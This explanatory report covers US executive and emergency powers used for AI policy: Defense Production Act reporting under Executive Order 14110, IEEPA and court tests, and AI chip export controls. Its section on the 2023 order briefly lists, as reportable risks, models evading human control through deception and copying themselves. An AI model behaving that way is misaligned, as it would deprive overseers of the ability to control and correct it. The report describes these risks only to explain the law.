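# Executive and emergency powers as fast instruments of AI policy

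## What executive and emergency powers are, and why they are used for AI

Executive powers are the powers that a president, a minister or a government agency can use without first asking the legislature for a new law. Emergency powers are stronger, and can be used only after someone with the authority to do so declares an emergency. Since 2022 governments have used both to deal with artificial intelligence. Most of the cases are in the United States, where presidents and departments have used executive orders, export controls, purchasing rules and the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on industrial production for national defence. The European Commission has a similar but milder power to update parts of the EU's AI Act without a new law. Some legislators now want emergency powers written in advance for use in an AI crisis.

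Governments use executive and emergency powers for AI because developers release new models every few months, while a statute takes years if it passes at all. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* treated devastating AI-assisted cyberattacks as something that frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) might soon make possible. By June 2026, about two years later, President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine such models before release, apparently because of their cybersecurity risks, as the law firm Crowell & Moring recounted in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

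Over the same two years, Congress passed no comprehensive AI law. States were still passing their own laws when a panel in Washington debated federal preemption in December 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Utah lawmaker, objected to a federal bill that would hold back state rules for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

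It is also not clear that Congress will pass an AI statute soon. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Democrats won both chambers in November, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats will have 56, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The president can also veto bills, and Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Officials who want to act this year have to use powers that Congress has already granted, nearly all of them for purposes other than AI.

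### The ladder of instruments

American officials have roughly six ways to tell or ask a company to do something, listed below from most procedure to least.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over his veto | Everyone its terms cover |
| Notice-and-comment rule | An agency with rulemaking power under a statute, after it publishes a draft and takes public comments | Everyone the rule covers, within the limits of that statute |
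| Interim final rule | The same agency, without waiting for comments first | The same people as an ordinary rule |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; private parties only where a statute or the Constitution supplies the power |
| Company-specific letter | An agency with legal authority to send one | The company that receives it |
| Informal request | Any official | Nobody, in law |

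The instruments in the lower half of the ladder are quicker, but the table does not rank them by force. Executive orders, for example, get the most press, but they don't always create new legal obligations. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order puts no duty on any private party, carries no penalty and changes no statute. The legal definition of AI stays the same until Congress amends it.

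On 26 August 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, told the chipmaker Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export certain chips to China and Russia. This kind of letter, called an "is-informed" letter, covers one company and one kind of export, and takes effect immediately without a published rule. Because it was backed by export-control regulations, the letter bound Nvidia more tightly than Executive Order 14434 binds any company.

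Interim final rules fall between the two in visibility. In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to stay under the limits. On 17 October 2023, BIS issued an interim final rule restricting the modified chips. Skipping the comment period saved months, but the rule still came a year after the redesign.

The weakest of these powers is persuasion. On the day he signed Executive Order 14434, Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of six technology companies, in which they promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, but it can still have legal effect because, as Arnold & Porter pointed out, such promises can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

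### Declaring an emergency

In 1973, a Senate committee counted some 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive extraordinary authority in a national emergency. Most were standby powers, which Congress had enacted in advance for a president to activate by declaring an emergency. *National Emergency Powers* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) traces the practice to a proclamation by Woodrow Wilson in 1917. Some later proclamations limited the emergency to one policy area, and others set no limit.

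Congress tightened the rules for emergency powers in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act. Presidents must now declare an emergency formally, publish the declaration, name the statutes they intend to use and report to Congress. Congress can end the emergency, but in practice it needs enough votes to override a veto. The Act does not define "national emergency". Scholars have usually taken the term to mean something sudden that nobody could have planned for, which fits AI poorly because people have been warning about it for years. But the president decides whether an emergency exists, and in recent litigation the government has argued that no court may review that decision. Some powers, including those under the Defense Production Act (DPA), require no declaration.

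Presidents have declared most national emergencies in order to use one statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It was the sole or primary authority in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, according to a count cited by the Institute for Law & AI. If the president finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, IEEPA lets him investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, as in the familiar case of economic sanctions.

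IEEPA does not cover an American developer's sale to an American customer if no foreign interest is involved. It also exempts "informational materials", and it is unsettled whether that exemption covers a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, when someone sends them overseas.

President Biden used IEEPA on AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify the foreign customers who rent computing power from them. The worry was that foreigners who could not buy restricted chips would rent them instead. Biden relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015, more than eight years earlier, and did not declare a new one. Although it was acting under emergency powers, the department followed the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure, which begins with a proposed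 rule, and published one in January 2024.

### How courts test a claim of power

The usual starting point is a case from 1952. During the Korean War President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills and head off a strike, and the Supreme Court stopped him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that later courts took up as the standard framework. He sorted what presidents do into three categories:

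- With Congress's authorisation, express or implied, the president is at his strongest, because he has his own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he has only his own constitutional powers to rely on. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the answer depends heavily on circumstances.
- Against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

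Government lawyers defending an AI measure will nearly always claim the first category and point to a statute. The dispute is then over what the statute means. Under the major questions doctrine, the bigger the power an official claims, the more clearly Congress must have granted it. Judges are especially wary when an agency finds a large new power in an old law that nobody had read that way before. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court held that permission to "waive or modify" student-aid rules did not include permission to cancel $430 billion of debt.

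The latest test of an emergency statute concerned tariffs, not AI. In February and April 2025 Trump used IEEPA to announce tariffs, first on Canada, Mexico and China and then on almost every trading partner. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The statute lists nine verbs for what he may do to imports and exports, and none refers to duties. The government could not find any other law in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. The majority also thought tariffs were different in kind from blocking or prohibiting a transaction, and it declined to define the other limits of the power to regulate imports.

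The holding has a narrow effect on AI policy. A president cannot use IEEPA to put a tariff on imported chips, but his power to forbid the sale of an American model to a foreign buyer is about the same as before, and the question about informational materials is still open.

The ruling is less clear on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that passage, so it is not binding precedent. Justice Kagan and two others agreed with the result but thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to reach it, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026). Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, read "regulate" to include tariffs. Roberts's position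 probably carries more weight than three votes suggest, since, as he noted, the Court had already rejected nearly the same argument for exempting emergency statutes when it decided the student-debt case. A government that claimed the DPA authorizes a licensing system for all frontier models should expect challengers to invoke the doctrine. A duty to answer questions is much less vulnerable to that objection.

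Measures taken under fast powers can stay in effect for months even if the president had no authority to impose them. In the tariff case, the lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their rulings during the appeals. The tariffs therefore applied to most American import trade for most of a year, until the Supreme Court decided that the president lacked the power to impose them.

### What lawyers expected in 2024, and what happened

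In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI asked whether the government could track and license frontier AI using only existing laws. It concluded that the government could not, but ranked eleven groups of authorities by likely usefulness. The DPA came first, because the October 2023 order was already using it to make developers report on their models. Export controls came second and emergency powers third, followed by conditions on federal contracts and grants, and then the consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Below these were foreign-investment review, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright, antitrust, the statutes on biological and chemical weapons, and the programme that controls dangerous pathogens.

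The list has held up fairly well as a guide to which tools officials would use. The prominent uses since then have involved tools from its top half. An export-control letter in 2026 took offline two models belonging to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the Pentagon used its position as a customer to blacklist the company.

The list was a poorer guide to what the tools would be used for, because it was written with safety oversight in mind. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 used a funding condition against regulation, making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law displaces conflicting state AI laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) observed that none of the main federal moves against state AI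 laws that year was a statute.

Contract conditions also deserve more caution than they got in 2024. Courts generally let a president attach conditions to federal contracts if the conditions have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing, and the Institute for Law & AI thought AI safety conditions would probably meet that test. Their reach would be wide, since federal contractors employ about one in five American workers, according to the Center for American Progress. Its paper *The White House* urged the Biden administration to use this power on workplace AI. The think tank also reported that challengers had won injunctions against two of Biden's contractor rules, on vaccination and the minimum wage, but argued that the courts' reasoning would not carry over to AI. That may be right, but the two recent losses suggest that the standard is less lenient in practice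 than its wording implies.

### Four questions for every case

The first is speed. A useful measure is the implementation lag, which is the time from signing an instrument to the first duty that binds a private party. An order can make headlines the day it is signed but not bind any company for a year, or at all.

Assessing a measure's legality also requires knowing which statute or constitutional power the government relied on and whether a judge has reviewed it. Many of these measures never reach a court. Critics called the 2023 reporting requirement unlawful, for example, but nobody had sued by the time of the 2024 memorandum, so no court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

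Reversal covers whether and how the measure ended. A court may strike it down, the president who issued it or a successor may revoke it with a signature, or the underlying statute may lapse. Reversal also covers what companies and agencies keep doing afterwards.

The last question is who had a say in the decision. A notice-and-comment rule lets anyone object in public before it takes effect, and the agency must give reasons. When the government instead sends a letter to one company, the public may not know about it until the company discloses it.

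## The 2023 order that made AI developers report under the Defense Production Act

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies. But Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require companies building the largest AI models to tell the government about their training runs, their security and their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the power to bind private companies.

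### What the Act lets a president do

Congress passed the Act in 1950 with seven parts, called titles. In 1953 it let four of them expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Those four had allowed presidents to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer and real-estate loans. Titles I, III and VII are still in use.

Title I decides who gets served first. A federal agency can put a priority rating on a contract, and the supplier must then fill that contract before any unrated one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used ratings to get masks and ventilators on the government's timetable. Title I also has a broader power, to "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which no president has used since the end of the Cold War. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that a president could in theory use it to send scarce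 chips only to developers who met safety conditions, but thought this unlikely because it would be far more aggressive than anything tried before. (In 2026 the Pentagon did threaten to use Title I against Anthropic.)

Title III lets the president offer grants, loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments to build up production of goods needed for defence. He must first determine that the product is essential to national defence and that Title III is the cheapest and quickest way to fix the shortage, and he can't delegate that decision. Biden made such a determination in March 2023 for printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging.

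Section 708, one of the general provisions in Title VII, lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits over their cooperation. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that Trump used it in 2026 to bring arms manufacturers together during the war with Iran. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that AI developers could use the same section to agree on safety standards, or even on a pause.

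Section 4.2 of Biden's order used another part of Title VII, section 705, which is a power to ask questions.

### Section 705

The current text of section 705, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person, as he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. He can require people to file reports and keep records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power includes "industry studies" of how well American industry can support national defence.

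The law limits this power. Before officials use it, someone with authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish its answers unless the president determines that keeping them secret would harm national defence. A person who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A large AI company could easily pay the fine, but the risk of prison would probably matter to its executives.

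Presidents had long ago delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS, its export-control bureau. BIS mostly uses it to survey particular industries. It finished a survey of information and communications technology supply chains in February 2022, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

The executive order cited the Defense Production Act without naming section 705. But it required "information, reports, or records", which is close to the section's wording, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later confirmed that section 705 was the basis.

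### Who had to report, and what

The duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what the order called dual-use foundation models. Under *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), such a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

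Companies had to report on four matters:

- **Training.** Any training under way or planned, and how the company protected it against sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights.** Who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept them from being stolen.
- **Red-team results.** How the model performed when testers deliberately tried to make it do harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.
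- **Computing clusters.** The existence, location and total computing power of any very large cluster. This duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one, including individuals and companies that trained no models themselves.

The reporting duty covered plans as well as finished models, so a company could have to report before it had trained anything. Section 4.2 entitled the government only to information and gave it no power to stop a training run or block a release.

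### The thresholds

Nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous before it exists, but a company can estimate beforehand how much computation training it will take. The order therefore set computation thresholds that would apply until the commerce secretary replaced them. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed changes in September 2024.

| What had to be reported | Order of October 2023 | BIS proposal of September 2024 |
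|---|---|---|
| General models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Trained with more than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | Peak speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, machines in one data centre, links of over 100 gigabits per second | Peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, links of over 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

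An operation here is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication or an addition. There is a common rule of thumb for estimating how many of them a training run needs:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. For each token, the model does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. BIS also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations in its proposal.

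Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13). The total is 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26, so the company has to report. With 16 trillion tokens, the total falls to 9.6 × 10^25 and the company doesn't have to report. The two models would be practically indistinguishable, and a company could avoid reporting by leaving out about 6% of its data.

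The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower. A model with ten billion parameters would cross it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The order did not explain the difference, but presumably its drafters worried that a fairly small model trained on genetic or protein sequences could help someone design a pathogen.

A cluster running at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the 10^26-operation threshold for general models in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical peak, so training would take longer, but a cluster that met the threshold could still produce a reportable model within weeks.

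Any threshold based on computation is crude, because computation measures what went into a model and not what it can do. Omaar (2024) objected to this one in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. The objection is reasonable if the goal is to find every dangerous model, but weaker if the goal is to decide which companies should answer questions, because a developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold only has to do some paperwork.

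### From the order to the survey

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports. On 26 January, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the models the order covered.

BIS could move this fast because section 705 does not require it to issue a regulation first. It also did not need to consult the public. It already had the power to send surveys, and its staff did so regularly. By 29 January the department was announcing on social media that companies had to report, but it published no details for months.

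Little is known about how the companies responded. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that it had collected information through the survey, and it mentioned companies that had completed it, but it did not name them, say how many there were or describe their answers. The confidentiality rule in section 705 explains much of why so little is public. The rule protects trade secrets and security arrangements, which companies would otherwise be reluctant to describe in writing, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the reports were complete or useful to officials.

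### The quarterly rule that never took effect

The order had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. On 11 September 2024, seven and a half months after sending the survey, BIS published a proposed rule that would have turned the survey into a permanent reporting system.

Under the proposal, a company would have emailed BIS each quarter about any reportable training run or cluster, including those it planned for the next six months. A company that intended to start a large run in August would have had to give notice by 15 April. BIS would then have sent it detailed questions, with 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have had to confirm this every quarter for the next seven quarters.

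The burden would have been small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all with ample money and computing power, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies reported. BIS also said that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for general models, so at first the government would mostly have learned about models that companies were still planning or training.

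The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). BIS had not yet issued a final rule. The proposed rule had cited Biden's order as one of its legal authorities, alongside the Defense Production Act.

BIS sent its first demands in less than three months using a power it already had, but could not finish a rule in the remaining year of Biden's term. If it had proposed the rule in early 2024, when the survey went out, it might well have had time. A later president could still have repealed a final rule, but normally only through another rulemaking.

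### Was it lawful?

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups argued that Biden had misused the Act. In March 2024 a subcommittee of the Republican-led House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the order under the title "White House Overreach on AI".

The Institute for Law & AI called two of the critics' arguments "legally dubious", and that seems right. The first was that the Defense Production Act is about production, not restriction. But section 4.2 of the order restricted nothing, since a company that sent in its reports could train and release whatever it liked. The second was that AI was not a national emergency, but section 705 of the Act does not require one.

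A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that Biden was using a Cold War defence law in an order driven by broader worries about "societal harms", such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses. This is a fair description of the whole order, which covered everything from civil rights to labour, but it fits section 4.2 less well because the questions there were mainly about security, weapons and cyberattacks. The paper also described section 4.2 as imposing testing requirements, but at least until NIST issued its guidance, companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run.

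BIS made the government's case in its 2024 proposal. The Act defines "national defense" to include military production, homeland security and directly related activities. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI models. It said the government therefore needs to know which companies are building the most capable models, whether those models are reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. Buyers ordinarily ask such questions about important suppliers, and the questions fall well within the scope of a study of the industrial base.

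BIS also wanted to know whether a model could help terrorists or foreign adversaries develop weapons. This question has a weaker link to industrial capacity. BIS said the answers would show whether the government needed to invest in the defence industry to counteract such dangers. That is possible, but the argument looks designed to fit the statute, because the more obvious reason to ask whether a model can help make a biological weapon is to find out whether the model is dangerous.

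The critics' best argument was that the order demanded reports indefinitely, whereas each of BIS's earlier surveys had described an industry at one moment. The Institute for Law & AI dismissed the other objections but thought indefinite reporting was unusual and might be executive overreach. It also noted that when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to ordinary peacetime surveys, saying they would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

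Bush's objection lost most of its legal force in 2003, when Congress expressly approved industry studies. But both sides can cite the amendment. Critics can say that a "study" has an end, and that a permanent reporting system is in effect regulation. Defenders can answer that the authority "includes" studies, which suggests that it covers other things too, and that the section has always allowed the president to require reports and record-keeping.

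If the question had reached a court, the government would probably have won on the January 2024 survey, which differed from BIS's earlier surveys mainly in its subject. The quarterly rule would have been harder to defend. Judges might have asked why a study of industrial capacity required a company to keep filing reports for almost two years after it had stopped doing reportable work. The government would still have had a decent case, since it was asking a few very large companies for information, not telling them what to build.

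No court ruled on whether the reporting requirement was legal. A plaintiff normally has to show that a measure harms it, and many of the loudest critics were politicians and think tanks that had no models to report. For the few companies that did have to report, the burden was modest, and suing would have drawn attention to whatever they did not want to report. The quarterly rule was only a proposal, and courts generally wait for a final rule before they hear a challenge. The order was then revoked, so the legal question remains open if a president tries to impose a similar requirement.

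### A law that keeps expiring

A future president would also need the Defense Production Act to be in force. Most of it is temporary, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. The last long renewal, in a 2018 law, kept the Act in force until 30 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*.

Congress missed that deadline, and most of the Act lapsed in October 2025. Agencies could no longer sign new priority-rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, although they could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that were already rated, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. In November, Congress revived the Act until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). In December, it extended the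 Act to 30 September 2026 through the annual defence bill (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

A stopgap spending law extended the Act again in early September 2026. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) listed defence production among the programmes extended. The new expiry date is probably 11 December 2026, the general limit for authority granted under that law, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). A separate bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would extend the Act by five years and change parts of it.

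It is unclear whether section 705 stays in force if the Act lapses. Its text lets the president use its powers for two years after the Act ends. But Congress did not include it among the few provisions exempted from expiry, so a company that received a survey during a lapse could argue that it did not have to answer. Either way, a permanent reporting system for AI would depend on a law that Congress has recently been renewing for months at a time.

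Presidents of both parties keep finding new uses for the Act. On 22 October 2026, less than two weeks before the midterm elections and with fuel prices high, Trump determined that producing and refining petroleum was essential to national defence, which allowed him to offer financial support under Title III, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that his administration planned to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production.

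Nine days earlier, Grabow (2026) had complained in *The Defense Production Act* that the Act had become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". He was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and was mainly criticising subsidies. The oil decision supports his point about how widely presidents use the Act, but it does less to settle the argument over AI. Congress explicitly included energy production in the Act's definition of national defence, but not AI, so a president who wants reports from AI developers still has to argue, as BIS did, that their models matter to the defence industry.

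## Export controls on AI chips and the rescinded Diffusion Rule

Export control is the US government's fastest standing power over AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can forbid a foreign sale from the day it publishes a rule or the day a company receives a letter from it. Unlike the Defense Production Act, the main export-control statute lets BIS refuse a sale outright and has no expiry date.

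### A statute that skips the usual procedure

President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. The act covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements it through the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly concern items with both civilian and military uses. The regulations include a control list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations. They also restrict sales to particular companies and people (the Entity List) and sales for particular uses, such as building missiles.

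The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the export regulations define "item" and "export" broadly. Software and data count as items, and a company can export something by showing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which became important when BIS wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. But the regulations generally don't cover material published without restrictions, including open-source software.

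The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to go through notice and comment for most rules, and it lets people sue over unreasonable decisions. Section 1762(a) of the 2018 Act, codified at 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), exempts nearly everything BIS does under the statute from the sections on both rulemaking and judicial review (*Administrative procedure*, 2024). The president must still notify two congressional committees before amending the regulations, and explain why. A company can argue in court that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory authority, but not simply that the agency reasoned badly.

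The older export law had the same exemption but included a statement that Congress wanted controls issued as proposals first, "to the extent practicable" (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*). Section 1762 has no such statement. BIS often invites comments anyway, usually after publishing the rule.

BIS also sets a policy for reviewing license applications for each kind of export, such as a "presumption of denial", under which it refuses nearly all applications, or "case-by-case review", under which officials weigh each one. It can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the control list.

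### Letters to a single company

Many controls on the use of an item apply only if the exporter knows, or has reason to suspect, that the buyer will use it for a forbidden purpose. A chipmaker selling to a Chinese cloud company can usually say that it doesn't know. BIS can remove that defence by telling the company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a certain export carries an unacceptable risk of forbidden use.

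The August 2022 letter to Nvidia covered the A100 and the forthcoming H100. The government's stated concern was military use in China and Russia. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of sales that quarter were at risk. The letter served as a stopgap until BIS published a general rule six weeks later.

In April 2025 the government used the same power to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market and that the published rules allowed. On 9 April it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China would now require a licence, because buyers might use the chip in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. Other companies learned of the new limit from Nvidia's disclosure to investors, because BIS had not published a rule.

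### The rules of 2022 and 2023

BIS has since issued five major rules on AI chips, none with prior public comment.

| Rule | Released | Exporters had to comply from |
|---|---|---|
| First chip controls | 7 October 2022 | 7 to 21 October 2022, depending on the provision |
| Revised chip controls | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | 15 May 2025, but BIS never enforced it |
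| H200 rule | 13 January 2026 | 15 January 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | 15 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |

The 2022 rule restricted advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and sales for Chinese supercomputers, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised in *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia cut the A100's chip-to-chip data speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second without changing its computing performance. By early November 2022, about a month after the rule, it was offering the modified chip to Chinese customers as the A800.

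BIS needed a year to respond. Its 2023 revision dropped the link-speed test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers involved

The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, far above the new main limit of 4,800. BIS also limited performance per unit of chip area to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many small chips. BIS said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it wanted to restrict China's access to technologies that would modernise its military. The rule took effect a month before the comment period closed on 18 December. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the limits on its data-centre chips applied immediately.

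Within weeks, Nvidia was preparing the H20. It performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began. Nvidia kept the chip's memory fast, which matters a lot for running trained models. This time the government took about 18 months to respond, with the April 2025 letter.

BIS could bind exporters within days or weeks once it had decided what to restrict. But once a threshold was published, engineers knew which measurement to reduce, and Nvidia could do that quickly by cutting down a chip it already made. A vaguer standard would have been harder to design around, but companies would have been less sure what they could sell.

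### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, to control where AI computing power went worldwide. In it, the agency argued that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits if trustworthy companies ran the models securely, so it proposed to ration chips by country and by the buyer's security.

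The rule sorted countries into three tiers, described in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025):

- Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the restrictions.
- About 120 countries faced caps. The usual national allowance was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although approved data-centre companies could go beyond it.
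- China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could not buy the chips.

BIS also added the weights of some AI models to the control list, under the code 4E091. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights private. Biden's reporting order used the same threshold, but under this rule a developer would have needed permission to send the weights to most countries. Open-weight models were exempt, even if they were just as capable.

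The rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply, the same day comments were due. BIS said companies should have time to study the rule and object before it bound them. This allowed more consultation than the earlier chip rules had, but it also left the decision to the next administration.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It told its enforcement staff to ignore the requirements and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. Chip companies and several of those countries had made similar arguments.

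The formal notice took another 18 months. Until then the rule remained in the regulations, and exporters who ignored it had only an announcement to protect them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) pointed out that it was also unclear what had happened to the parts of the rule that restated older policy.

This uncertainty may have let some chips reach Chinese companies. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters needed a licence to sell chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell to any company with a Chinese parent, even one outside China. *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that Chinese firms might previously have bought such chips without licences, but that Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. The dispute suggests that an announcement leaves the rules less clear than a repeal would.

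### Selling permission to export

The block on the H20 lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government had promised it licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's equivalent chip in China.

The deal is legally doubtful because the export statute bars the government from charging any fee in connection with a licence application (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)), and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government could argue that Nvidia and AMD volunteered the money, but that is hard to believe if they would not have received licences without paying. The companies had little reason to sue because they wanted to sell the chips, and anyone else would have struggled to show that the deal harmed them. In late August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet put the deal into a regulation.

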